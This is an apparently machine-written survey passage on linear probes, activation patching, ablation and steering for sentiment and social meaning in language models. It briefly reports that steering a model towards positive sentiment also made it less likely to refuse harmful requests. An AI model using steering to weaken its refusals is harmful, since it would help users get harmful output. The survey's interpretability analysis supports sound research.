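# Linear representations of sentiment, emotion, politeness and social intent in language models, and whether trust is encoded the same way

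## Activations, directions and the claim about social meaning

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. It converts the text into lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them step by step to produce these probabilities. Researchers often find that they can recover a property of the text, such as whether a film review is favourable, by multiplying each number in a list by a fixed weight and adding up the results. Such a property is called linearly decodable.

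Social and affective meaning is a demanding test for such rules because it depends on context. It includes sentiment (whether a text is positive or negative), emotion, politeness, a writer's intentions and perceived trustworthiness (how far a reader judges the writer to be sincere and reliable). Studies since 2023 have reported linear rules for several of these properties, and two studies in 2026 looked for trust directly.

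### From text to activations

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network built from a stack of similar layers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes how a transformer processes text. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each a number. For example, "cat" might become 1777. A lookup table then replaces that number with a vector, an ordered list of numbers that in current models usually has more than a thousand entries, and the model adds information about the token's position. Each layer updates this vector in turn. A final step turns the result into a probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The program picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

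The lookup table holds the same vector for "bad" whatever the sentence. That vector is misleading in a reply such as "not too bad actually", one of Braun's examples, and only the layers above can correct it by bringing in the neighbouring words. Attention heads do this by moving information from one token position to another. A small network called the MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each position separately.

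No layer replaces the vector it receives. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, write the update, with some details left out, as a sum:

vector after the layer = vector before the layer + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP

The running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of this vector with a fixed vector for each token in the vocabulary, multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the results. The larger the dot product, the more probable the token. The model therefore uses weighted sums throughout its own computation, which is one reason to expect that weighted sums might also recover what the activations encode.

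An activation belongs to a particular token and layer, so a researcher has to choose both, as well as which part of the layer to use. Some studies use the residual stream, while others use the output of individual attention heads. Llama-2-7b-chat, one of the models that Kim and colleagues examined, has 32 layers of 32 heads, so fitting a separate rule to each head means fitting 1,024 rules. Many studies use the last token of the text because information in these models flows only forwards, so only the last position can draw on the whole text.

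### Base and instruction-tuned models

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model's weights to make it better at predicting the next token in a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, since either could come next in a document. Developers then train the base model on examples of instructions and suitable responses, and often on human preferences between competing responses. The result is an instruction-tuned model, which behaves as an assistant and usually has "Instruct" or "Chat" in its name.

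Base models and instruction-tuned models have both gone through pretraining, and researchers sometimes call both "pretrained". That usage makes it harder to tell where a representation came from. Instruction tuning teaches a model to be polite, helpful and attentive to what a user wants, so it could plausibly create or strengthen the social distinctions that a researcher later finds in the activations.

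### Concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models represent high-level concepts as directions in a space of activations. This is the informal version given in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023). A direction is a vector, and its dot product with an activation is a single score. If the hypothesis holds for sentiment, favourable texts score high along some direction and unfavourable texts score low.

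The idea predates transformers and comes from word embeddings, which assign each word one fixed vector. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, took such vectors from a network trained only to predict words in broadcast news. The difference between the vectors for "apple" and "apples" was about the same as the difference between those for "car" and "cars". They used these differences to solve analogies of the form "a is to b as c is to what?" They subtracted the vector of a from that of b, added the vector of c, and looked for the word whose vector was closest in direction to the result. "King" minus "man" plus "woman" gave a vector very close to that of "queen". On 8,000 questions about grammatical forms, their best vectors gave the right answer 39.6% of the time, while guessing would be right well under 1% of the time.

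That result is striking for a network with no built-in grammar, but the network still got most of the questions wrong. Later results varied a good deal with the test. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, another set of word vectors, scored 75% on one collection of analogies and below 30% on a larger one.

Some concepts need more than one direction. Braun gives the example of gender and royalty, which together span a plane. "King" has one coordinate for maleness and another for royalty, and neither can be worked out from the other. Such a plane is a subspace, the set of all combinations of a few directions. Projecting an activation onto a plane gives two numbers, rather than the one that a single direction gives. Lee and colleagues include among their counterexamples a finding by Engels and colleagues that GPT-2 small and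 Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle. A single score would put two neighbouring days at opposite ends of a line, whereas two coordinates can keep every day next to both of its neighbours.

Findings like this count against the strong version of the hypothesis, which holds that networks represent every feature they use as a direction. The weak version holds only that they represent some features this way. Lee and colleagues object that the weak version is nearly impossible to refute, since a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of those features. They want researchers to state the claim for one feature, in one model, at one location, on one set of texts. The wording of the feature alone can determine the result. They cite work by Nanda and colleagues on a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear rules trained to tell black discs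 from white ones were right only 62–75% of the time. When the researchers relabelled the same discs as "mine" and "yours", accuracy rose to 99%. A poor result for "politeness" or "trust" could likewise reflect a badly chosen label.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Real activations have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the method. Suppose two positive texts have the activations (3,1) and (5,3), and two negative texts have (1,3) and (−1,1). The positive mean is (4,2) and the negative mean is (0,2). Subtracting the negative mean from the positive mean gives the mean-difference vector, (4,0). In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) computed one of their sentiment directions this way, from the residual stream at the adjectives in short film reviews.

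The vector (4,0) can be used as a classifier with a cut-off of 8, which is its dot product with the point halfway between the means, (2,2). A new text at (3,9) scores 4 × 3 + 0 × 9 = 12, so the classifier labels it positive. The 9 has no effect because the two groups had the same average on the second coordinate.

A linear probe is any classifier of this form. Its weights usually come from fitting labelled examples instead of subtracting averages, and different weights can fit the same examples. The weights (1,−1), which subtract the second coordinate from the first, also separate the four texts perfectly but classify the new one differently.

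| Text | Activation | Score with (4,0), positive above 8 | Score with (1,−1), positive above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | (3,1) | 12 | 2 |
| Positive | (5,3) | 20 | 2 |
| Negative | (1,3) | 4 | −2 |
| Negative | (−1,1) | −4 | −2 |
| New | (3,9) | 12 | −6 |

The two sets of weights may disagree because a second property, such as formality, raises both coordinates together. This would explain why the texts within each group differ only along (1,1). If so, the new text is very formal, and its first coordinate is high only because of that. The weights (1,−1) cancel out formality because their dot product with (1,1) is zero, while the weights (4,0) mix it with sentiment. Four texts are too few to settle whether this interpretation is right, and the new text lies far from all of them.

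Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, call the two kinds of vector representation vectors and probe vectors. A feature's representation vector is what the feature adds to the activation, here (4,0). To recover the feature, we multiply the activation by its probe vector, here (1,−1). The two vectors can point in different directions. To read a feature accurately, its probe vector must be nearly at right angles to the representation vectors of all the other features, so that they have little effect on its score.

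A model needs more dimensions if its features must be readable by linear probes. Suppose it can represent m features, of which at most k are present in any one text. Garg and colleagues prove that a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough to store all the features and recover them with linear probes to within a fixed error, and that no scheme can use far fewer. Older results show that about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough with non-linear decoding. The number needed grows roughly with the square of k for linear probes, but only roughly in proportion to k for non-linear decoding. A model could therefore store a feature as a direction even though no linear probe could read it accurately.

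Adding the representation vector (4,0) to the negative text at (1,3) moves it to (5,3), where one of the positive texts lies. Doing this inside a running model to see whether the output changes is called steering. Steering may change more than the intended feature. Braun cites a finding by Zou and colleagues that steering a model towards positive sentiment also made it less likely to refuse harmful requests.

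### The claim and its sources

By 2026, some authors treated linear representations of social meaning as established. Yeo, Churina and Jaidka wrote in *Do You Trust Me?* (January 2026) that pretrained models capture sentiment, politeness, emotion and social intent in "structured and often linearly decodable subspaces". They contrasted these with trustworthiness, arguing that it draws on how people speak as well as what they say and has no single linguistic signature, so it was unclear whether models would encode it too.

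They cite three works for the statement. *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) studies sentiment and emotion in Llama models. *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models* (Ju, Shao and colleagues, 2025) studies personality. The third, by Kim and colleagues, studies political perspective. Going by their titles, none of the three is about politeness or social intent, and personality and political perspective are at best related to social intent. Ju and colleagues told models which personality to adopt in their answers, and Kim and colleagues asked models to write as particular members of the US Congress. In both cases, the labels describe a role that the prompt assigned to the model, not an intention the model detected in someone else's text.

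The word "pretrained" also covers chat and instruction-tuned models. Kim and colleagues used only such models. Di Palma and colleagues used them for their main experiments and added one small base model for comparison. Only Ju and colleagues compared several base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Yeo and colleagues compare "base" with "fine-tuned" models, but all three of their base models are instruction-tuned, and they use "base" to mean a model before they trained it on trust labels.

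"Linearly decodable" can also mean different things. In the weakest sense, a linear probe only has to beat chance on texts it was not trained on, so 60% accuracy on an evenly split yes-or-no label can qualify. Kim and colleagues are stricter, counting a concept as linearly represented if linear probes predict it accurately and more flexible, non-linear probes do no better.

### Three separate questions

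The statement by Yeo and colleagues is easiest to assess as three claims: that a probe can decode social meaning from the activations, that pretraining put it there, and that the model uses it. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the others.

Decoding is the easiest to establish because it requires only labelled texts, a probe and a fair test. Lee and colleagues call this the formation of a representation and distinguish it from use, which means that the model's later computation depends on the representation. They complain that the literature often conflates the two. In the worked example, if every later layer used only the second coordinate, sentiment would still be perfectly decodable from the four texts, but adding (4,0) to an activation would not change the output. To test for use, a researcher has to intervene, by steering or by ablation (removing an activation, or its component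 along one direction), and check that the output changes in the way expected for the concept.

Neither a probe nor an intervention on a finished model can show where the representation came from. Pretraining might have separated the positive texts from the negative ones, or it might have left all four near (2,2) until instruction tuning separated them, and the final activations could be identical. Only a comparison with the base model can distinguish these histories. There is some evidence that pretraining data matters for factual relations. According to Lee and colleagues, Merullo and colleagues found linear structure for pairs that often occur together in the training text, such as countries and their capitals, but not for rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives. It is not yet known whether frequency causes the linear structure.

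## What a probe's accuracy shows, and how to test whether the model uses the signal

Evidence that a model encodes sentiment or politeness usually starts with a probe's accuracy. That accuracy depends on how the researcher built the probe and on any other differences between the two groups of texts, so researchers need controls before they can claim even that the probe decodes sentiment or politeness. The interventions that test whether the model uses the signal have their own pitfalls.

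### The logistic regression probe

Most probes are logistic regressions. A logistic regression takes a weighted sum of the activation and converts it into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation, w is the list of weights and b is a constant that shifts the cut-off. A sum of 0 becomes a probability of 0.5. In the worked example, the weights (1,−1) gave both positive texts a sum of 2 and both negative texts a sum of −2. These sums become probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12.

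To find the weights, a computer minimises a loss on labelled examples. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained probes to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones with this loss:

loss = −(1/N) Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + α‖w‖²

N is the number of sentences, and yᵢ is 1 for a grammatical sentence and 0 for an ungrammatical one. The first part is large when the probe is confident and wrong. The second part is a penalty equal to a constant α times the sum of the squared weights. Without the penalty, a probe that classified every training sentence correctly could keep lowering its loss by scaling up its weights, which would grow without limit.

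A probe's accuracy also depends on which layer and tokens it reads, and on the type of probe. Wang and colleagues fitted a separate probe to each layer and found that the middle layers generally did best. They read the activation at the last token, usually a punctuation mark. Other researchers average the activations of all tokens, which can dilute the signal from one telling phrase in a long text. Lee and colleagues describe a non-linear probe that recovered sentence syntax more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages, so a linear probe can miss information that the activations contain.

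A probe can also score well by recognising an author or a template, if texts by that author or built from that template appear in both the training set and the test set. Many studies report AUC (area under the curve) alongside accuracy or instead of it. AUC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive text a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. It is 0.5 for a probe that does no better than chance, and it does not depend on the cut-off between positive and negative scores.

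### Why success on the training texts proves nothing

Suppose a researcher labels 1,000 messages as polite or rude and records an activation of 4,096 numbers for each, the size used in Llama-2-7B. A linear probe trained on this data can match all 1,000 labels, even if the researcher chose them by coin toss.

We can see why by requiring the weighted sum to equal 1 for every polite message and −1 for every rude one. This gives 1,000 equations of the form w · hᵢ + b = ±1 with 4,097 unknowns, the 4,096 weights and b. If the points are in general position (no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on), the equations have a solution for every choice of signs. The same holds for n such points in d dimensions when n is at most d + 1.

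Beyond that limit, some labellings become impossible. Cover's theorem, which *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) states for boundaries through the origin, counts the ones that remain. With the constant b included, the number is

2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d)]

where C(a, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from a. For the four texts of the worked example, in two dimensions, the formula gives 14 of the 16 possible labellings. The two impossible ones put (3,1) and (1,3) in one group and (5,3) and (−1,1) in the other. Both pairs have their midpoint at (2,2), so no straight line can separate them.

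A linear probe can fit meaningless labels even when there are more texts than dimensions. According to the textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019), a linear rule can separate, on average, twice as many randomly labelled points as it has adjustable parameters. For the politeness probe, that limit is about 8,200 messages.

Only accuracy on texts that were not used to fit a probe can show that it has found something real. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) predicted people's birth years from activations in Llama-2-7B, measuring error on a scale where always guessing the average year would score 1. A probe fitted without a regularization penalty had an error of 0.05 on the people it was fitted to and 0.38 on other people. With a penalty, the errors were 0.27 and 0.28.

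### Baselines and controls

If 80% of the new texts are polite, a probe's 80% accuracy is no evidence that it detects politeness, because always answering "polite" would also score 80%, the majority-class rate. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each class, would give that rule 50%. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, probed models for the number of open brackets in Python code, where a few values make up most of the data, and found that overall and balanced accuracy differed by as much as 55 percentage points.

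A bag-of-words classifier tests whether vocabulary explains the probe's accuracy. It learns a weight for each word's count, ignores word order and doesn't use the language model. If it does as well as the probe, the probe may be responding only to words such as "please" and "terrible". The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) similarly warns that a probe for parts of speech might succeed by detecting word frequency, which correlates with part of speech.

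Comparing a model with an untrained one helps show how much training contributes to a probe's accuracy. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, fitted linear probes for parts of speech to ELMo, a non-transformer language model. The probes were 97.2% accurate on its first layer and 96.6% on its second. When Hewitt and Liang replaced those layers with an untrained network that received the same word vectors, accuracy was still 96.3%. Random weights preserve enough information about which word is present for a probe to predict its part of speech.

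Hewitt and Liang therefore devised control tasks, which measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising words. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because the tags are random, a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

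| Probe for parts of speech | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ELMo's first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Non-linear, ELMo's first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The non-linear probe's extra 0.1 points could easily come from its greater capacity to memorise. Linear probes were almost equally accurate on ELMo's second layer and the untrained network, but their selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 versus 20.6), so they depended less on word identity there.

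*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the method's assumption that activations contain no information about random labels, since activations encode word identity, which determines the tag. In that paper, a probe built from prompts scored 74.48% on random tags. This would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. This measure penalizes probes that are complicated or need many examples.

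Sentiment and politeness labels usually belong to whole texts, so a control that gives random tags to words cannot be applied directly. Shuffling the labels across all texts brings accuracy on new texts down to chance, but it also destroys any link between the label and a confounding property such as topic. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a more informative control. Its probes predicted which activations from a model's written reasoning would help it answer correctly, and success was more common at earlier positions. The control shuffled labels only among activations at the same position, so a probe could still learn the effect of position but nothing else. The real probes' AUC was higher than the controls' by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another. A study of politeness could similarly shuffle labels within each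 topic.

Testing a probe on another dataset checks whether it relies on features peculiar to its training texts. Wang and colleagues made their ungrammatical training sentences by inserting, deleting or shuffling words at random, then tested the probes on linguistic benchmarks with different kinds of errors. The probes separated grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones better than the models' own sentence probabilities did. They did worse than those probabilities on pairs of grammatical sentences that differed only in plausibility, as a probe for grammar should. Similarly, a good politeness probe should work on texts from a new source, and its score should not change when only the sentiment of a text changes.

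Random directions and random neurons are another baseline. Wang and colleagues found that even probes fitted to randomly chosen neurons could detect grammaticality to some extent. When information is spread this widely, decoding it from one direction does not show that the direction is special.

### The best of many probes

Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues (2021), in *Does My Representation Capture X?*, point out that a study has a separate probe for each combination of representation, task, probe type and setting. Even with one label and one probe type, testing every attention head in Llama-2-7b-chat gives 1,024 results, and the highest of them will be partly due to luck.

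The standard error of a measured accuracy shows how much luck to expect:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the true accuracy and n is the number of test texts. For a useless probe on a balanced test set of 400 texts, p is 0.5 and the standard error is 2.5 percentage points. A single such probe will rarely score above 55%. The best of 32 useless probes, one per layer, will score about 55% on average, and the best of 1,024 about 58%. With only 100 test texts, the best of 1,024 will reach about 66%. These figures assume that the probes make independent errors. Probes tested on the same texts tend to make similar mistakes, so the real inflation is usually smaller.

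The remedy is to choose the layer and settings on one set of texts and report the accuracy on another. Wang and colleagues chose them on artificial sentences and tested on the benchmarks. Even then, the "best layer" may mean little. In one of Jiang's tasks, probes were right every time at two to four consecutive layers, so the choice among them was arbitrary. In one small model, removing the probe's direction at one of two tied layers reduced the model's above-chance accuracy by 12–14%, while removing it at the other did not reduce it.

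### Activation patching

A probe that passes all these controls still shows only a correlation. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that many probes can reach the same accuracy with different directions, and that accuracy does not identify which of them, if any, the model uses. Activation patching tests this by moving activations from one run of the model to another. Tigges and colleagues describe the procedure for sentiment:

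1. Write two prompts of the same length that differ in sentiment, such as "This movie was great" and "This movie was terrible".
2. Run the model on the first prompt and save its activations.
3. Run it on the second prompt, but replace the activation at one place with the saved one.
4. Measure how far the output moves towards the output for the first prompt.

The usual measure is a logit difference. Logits are the scores a model gives to possible next tokens and then converts to probabilities. For example, a researcher might subtract the score for "bad" from the score for "good".

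Replacing a whole activation transfers everything in it, including properties unrelated to sentiment. Directional patching transfers only the score along one direction v, a vector of length 1:

new activation = a + (v · a_source − v · a) v

In the worked example, a is the negative text at (1,3) and the source is the positive text at (5,3). Patching along the unit vector in the direction (1,−1) moves the negative text to (3,1). This changes its sentiment but not its formality, which is represented by the sum of its coordinates and stays at 4.

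If the output changes, the transferred difference was enough to change it on those prompts. Patching along a random direction provides a baseline. Tigges and colleagues found that, at the best layer for each direction, patching along a logistic regression direction reversed the predicted sentiment for 16.8% of phrases from film reviews, compared with 0.6% for a random direction.

Emneby and colleagues used directional patching to test their birth-year probes. They gave the model one person's name, replaced the probe's score for that name with the score for another person's, and checked whether the predicted decade of birth moved to the second person's. The mean squared error was 13.7 without intervention, and patching with the unpenalised probe, which fit the data best, left it unchanged. Patching with the penalised probe reduced it to 7.1, close to the 6.4 achieved with a direction trained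 specifically to change the output.

They trace the failure to how regression assigns weights. Along each independent direction of variation in the activations, the weight is

weight = covariance with the label / (variance + λ/n)

where λ is the strength of the penalty and n is the number of examples. Suppose one direction has a variance of 10 and a covariance of 1, while another is almost constant, with a variance of 0.0001 and a chance covariance of 0.0001. Without a penalty, the weights are 0.1 and 1, so the nearly constant direction dominates. If λ/n is 1.25, the weights become 0.089 and 0.00008. Testing on new data does not always reveal the problem. In a small transformer, the unpenalised probe was also more accurate on held-out sequences, yet it had virtually no effect on the output. The theory covers probes that predict numbers, and Emneby and colleagues have not extended it to logistic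 probes.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a probe for whether statements are true. It used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation into a small number of active features, to find out what the probe was detecting. Removing features chosen partly by how active they were changed the model's behaviour 17.6% of the time, nearly three times the rate for removing the features best aligned with the probe.

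Patching can also mislead in the other direction. Emneby and colleagues cite Makelov and colleagues' warning that unnatural activation values can trigger pathways the model doesn't normally use. Copying scores from real texts reduces that risk.

### Ablation

Patching tests whether a signal is enough to change the output. Ablation tests whether the model needs it. Researchers remove a whole activation by replacing it with zeros or with an average, and a component along one direction by subtracting it:

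new activation = h − (h · v) v

Jiang argues that a model's performance after ablating a probe's direction doesn't show whether the model needed the concept, because removing one direction rarely removes the information. Suppose a model stores the same label y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first coordinate. Ablation leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can still read the label perfectly. The model's performance collapses if it uses the first coordinate, even though the label is still available, and doesn't change if it uses the second, even though it depends on the label.

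Jiang trained small models on formal puzzles, such as whether a string contains an odd number of ones. After Jiang removed a probe's direction, a newly fitted probe recovered the original accuracy in every case checked. Jiang then removed one probe direction after another until no linear probe beat chance or 100 directions had been removed. For two of the puzzles, removing a single direction had reduced the models' above-chance accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing the larger subspace reduced it by 78–98% in nine of ten cases, while removing random subspaces of the same size reduced it by at most 4%. In one training run, removing 23 directions brought new probes down to chance but did not affect the model's performance, so the model evidently did not need the information to be linearly readable at that layer.

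A probe can be most accurate at one layer while ablation does the most damage at another. Jiang fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model, to track how deeply brackets were nested. The probe was most accurate at layer 11, but removing its direction did the most damage at layer 7.

### Steering and its limits

Steering with a vector s, often the mean-difference vector, gives:

new activation = a + λs

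Here λ is the steering strength. In the worked example, adding (4,0) five times would move the negative text at (1,3) to (21,3), far from any of the four examples. A real model may produce incoherent text when its activations are moved that far.

A gradual change in the output as λ rises is good evidence that the direction can influence the model, but weaker evidence that the model relies on it when processing ordinary text. If adding a politeness vector makes a model write more politely, the vector affects the model's own style. Testing whether the model also uses the vector to judge other people's politeness would require measuring a different output, such as its rating of a fixed message.

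Steering also fails often. Braun tested 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7b-chat and measured the share of inputs for which steering pushed the answer the wrong way on each behaviour. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions and when the two groups of examples were well separated along the vector. Vectors built from differently worded prompts pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, so successful steering does not show that a vector is the one direction the model uses.

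Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six instruction-tuned models and 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety. They measured how steeply the logit difference rose with λ and compared it with a signal-to-noise ratio, which is the squared length of the mean-difference vector divided by the total variance within the two groups. In the worked example, this ratio is 16/4 = 4. Across models, datasets and layers, the correlation between the ratio and the effect of steering was 0.76. The tests used multiple-choice questions, so they did not measure whether steered models still wrote fluently.

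A steering experiment that finds no effect also needs careful interpretation. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear rule recovered a truth label perfectly, but adding its direction at small strengths produced no truthful answers in 1,000 trials at each strength. The model gave no truthful answers without steering either, so the experiment could have detected only an increase. The largest of these strengths was also under 9% of the typical length of an activation, so the result doesn't rule out an effect at higher strengths.

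### Four standards of evidence

The table puts the possible findings in order of strength, with the main explanation that each leaves open.

| Finding | Evidence needed | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | Accuracy above the majority-class rate on new texts, with the layer chosen beforehand | The probe reads vocabulary, topic or length |
| Decodable beyond wording | Better results than a bag-of-words classifier and an untrained model | The probe reads habits of one dataset |
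| Transferable | Success on a dataset from another source, without refitting | The model never uses the signal |
| Causally used | A larger effect on the relevant output than random directions have | The intervention also changes another property |

A more accurate probe does not always have more influence on the output. The penalised birth-year probe fitted the data less closely than the unpenalised one but had far more influence. Similarly, *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that categories were often decodable in Qwen3 14B along directions that had only a weak effect on its word predictions. Accuracy from one direction and steering results from another are therefore not evidence, even together, that the model uses the signal the probe detects.

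## Sentiment as a single direction

Evidence that a language model can store a text's sentiment in a single number predates transformers. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network, which reads text one piece at a time and keeps updating a fixed set of numbers, called units. Their network had 4,096 units and learned to predict the next byte (roughly the next letter) in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without sentiment labels. When they later fitted classifiers to the network's final state, they noticed that one unit tracked sentiment. A cut-off on that unit alone classified IMDB film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 units.

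Holding the unit at 1 made the network write favourable reviews, and holding it at −1 produced unfavourable ones, although some of these contained positive sentences. This "sentiment neuron" is a direction that coincides with a single coordinate. The network was trained only on reviews, where the sentiment so far strongly predicts the words that follow. Such a unit might be much less useful in a model trained on general text.

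### Five ways of finding the direction

Tigges and colleagues looked for sentiment in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of transformers trained on general text. All the models were base models, so instruction tuning cannot explain the results. They generated short film reviews from a template, such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". A model should continue this with a word like "great", or with a word like "terrible" if the review contains "horrible" and "hated" instead. They filled the template from 85 adjectives, 30 of which they kept for testing, and eight verbs.

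They computed a sentiment direction from the activations at the adjectives in five ways. Two were the mean difference and the weights of a logistic regression probe. The other three were:

- K-means sorts the activations into two clusters without using the labels, and takes the direction from one cluster's centre to the other's.
- Principal component analysis (PCA) takes the direction along which the activations vary most, again without labels.
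- Distributed alignment search (DAS) adjusts a direction until patching along it changes the model's output as much as possible.

Tigges and colleagues compared the five directions using cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 100% for vectors that point the same way and 0% for vectors at right angles. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the cosines between pairs of directions ranged from 72.6% (DAS and k-means) to 99.1% (logistic regression and the mean difference). None of the five had a cosine above 2.4% with a random direction. They concluded that all five are noisy approximations of the same direction.

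Two directions at the lower end of that range can still classify the same text differently. In the worked example, the vectors (4,0) and (1,−1) have a cosine of 71%, but they classified the new text differently. All five methods also used the same adjectives in the same sentence, where little besides sentiment varied, so PCA could hardly have found a direction for topic or formality.

A better test is whether the directions pick out positive and negative words in ordinary text. Tigges and colleagues used the directions to score words from OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, and took the 0.1% with the highest scores and the 0.1% with the lowest. GPT-4 then labelled each word as positive, negative or neutral in its context. The directions matched GPT-4's labels for 78–89% of these words, and the direction found by logistic regression matched most often. These figures cover only the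 highest- and lowest-scoring words, and the human check of GPT-4's labels was cursory.

### Negation

A sentiment direction in the first layer may do little more than score individual words, so that "fail" scores low in every sentence. If the model uses context, a negated word's score should change in later layers. Tigges and colleagues collected 27 examples of negation, such as "You never fail" and "Don't doubt it", and compared each negated word's score in the first and tenth layers of GPT-2 small. The score switched between negative and positive in 78% of cases along the PCA direction, 96% along the k-means and DAS directions, and 100% along the logistic regression direction.

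Tigges and colleagues traced part of the mechanism for the word "hesitate". A neuron in an early layer is active at "hesitate" when a negation comes before it, as in "I would not hesitate". One of the neuron's inputs comes from an attention head that moves information from the preceding word to "hesitate" if that word is "not", but not if it is "always". Other neurons that contribute strongly to the sentiment direction respond to "but" after "not bad", or to "however" after something negative. The researchers call these examples anecdotal, and the test used only 27 phrases. Even so, a fixed list of word scores could not make a word's sentiment switch with context.

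### Patching on real reviews

Tigges and colleagues tested whether the directions affect the output of Pythia-1.4b by patching along them. They fitted each direction to the templated reviews and tested it on phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of one-sentence film reviews with human sentiment ratings for every phrase. They dropped the 17% of phrases that the model misclassified and paired the rest by length, which gave 460 pairs of one positive and one negative phrase. They then swapped the two phrases' sentiment scores at a single layer and counted how often the model's preference between "Positive" and "Negative" reversed.

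The table sets these results beside the agreement with GPT-4 on ordinary words.

| Direction | Agreement with GPT-4 on words | Outputs reversed, templated reviews | Outputs reversed, real reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 86% | 100% | 53.5% |
| Logistic regression | 89% | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Mean difference | 80% | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| K-means | 78% | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| PCA | 81% | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Random | – | 0% | 0.6% |

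Every sentiment direction had far more effect than a random one, even on real reviews that don't resemble the template. Each patching figure is the best result from any layer, so chance may have inflated it slightly, but not enough to explain the gap between 12% and 0.6%. Directions from the middle layers transferred best. If the directions captured only the sentiment of individual words, those from the first layer would probably have transferred as well.

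The direction found by logistic regression classified words best, three percentage points ahead of DAS, but patching it reversed less than a third as many outputs on real reviews as patching the DAS direction. The comparison is imperfect because the word scores come from the first layer of GPT-2 small and the patching results from Pythia-1.4b. But both patching results come from the same model and test, and the gap between them is consistent with the birth-year experiments of Emneby and colleagues, where the probe that fitted its data best had no effect on the output.

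DAS may have a larger effect because its direction lies closer to the one that later layers use, since the search optimized it to change the output rather than to separate labels. Another possible explanation is that patching along it pushes activations to unnatural values, a risk that Tigges and colleagues mention along with overfitting. Overfitting to the template can't explain the 53.5%, because the search didn't use the real reviews, but unnatural activations could. The simpler directions have a weaker effect, but they are a useful check because nobody selected them for their effect on the output.

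Tigges and colleagues also used the sentiment direction to steer GPT-2 small. They had the model continue an enthusiastic film review while they subtracted larger and larger multiples of the direction at the first layer. The continuations became steadily more negative and remained largely coherent, though the demonstration used only one prompt.

### How much performance depends on the direction

Tigges and colleagues used ablation to measure how much a model relies on the direction. They gave Pythia-2.8b SST reviews followed by "Review Sentiment:", using only reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. They then removed the component along the DAS direction from every token at every layer.

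Ablating the sentiment direction reduced accuracy from 100% to 62%. Guessing between two labels would give 50%, so the ablation removed 38 of the 50 percentage points above chance, or 76%. It also reduced the logit difference by 71%, while ablating random directions changed both measures by less than 1%.

*Nine Emotion Centroids* (Radwan, 2026) reports that a similar ablation had very different effects on three newer models. Radwan built the direction without positive or negative labels, by averaging a model's activations over about 50 short passages for each of nine categories (eight emotions, such as joy and fear, and a neutral one) and taking the direction along which the nine averages vary most. Radwan removed this direction at every token and layer while the models classified 872 sentences from SST-2, the two-class version of the Treebank. The last column of the table shows the result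 of the calculation above for each model.

| Model | Source of the direction | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8b | DAS on templated reviews | 100% | 62% | 76% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Emotional passages | 87.96% | 82.45% | 15% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Emotional passages | 84.40% | 68.58% | 46% |
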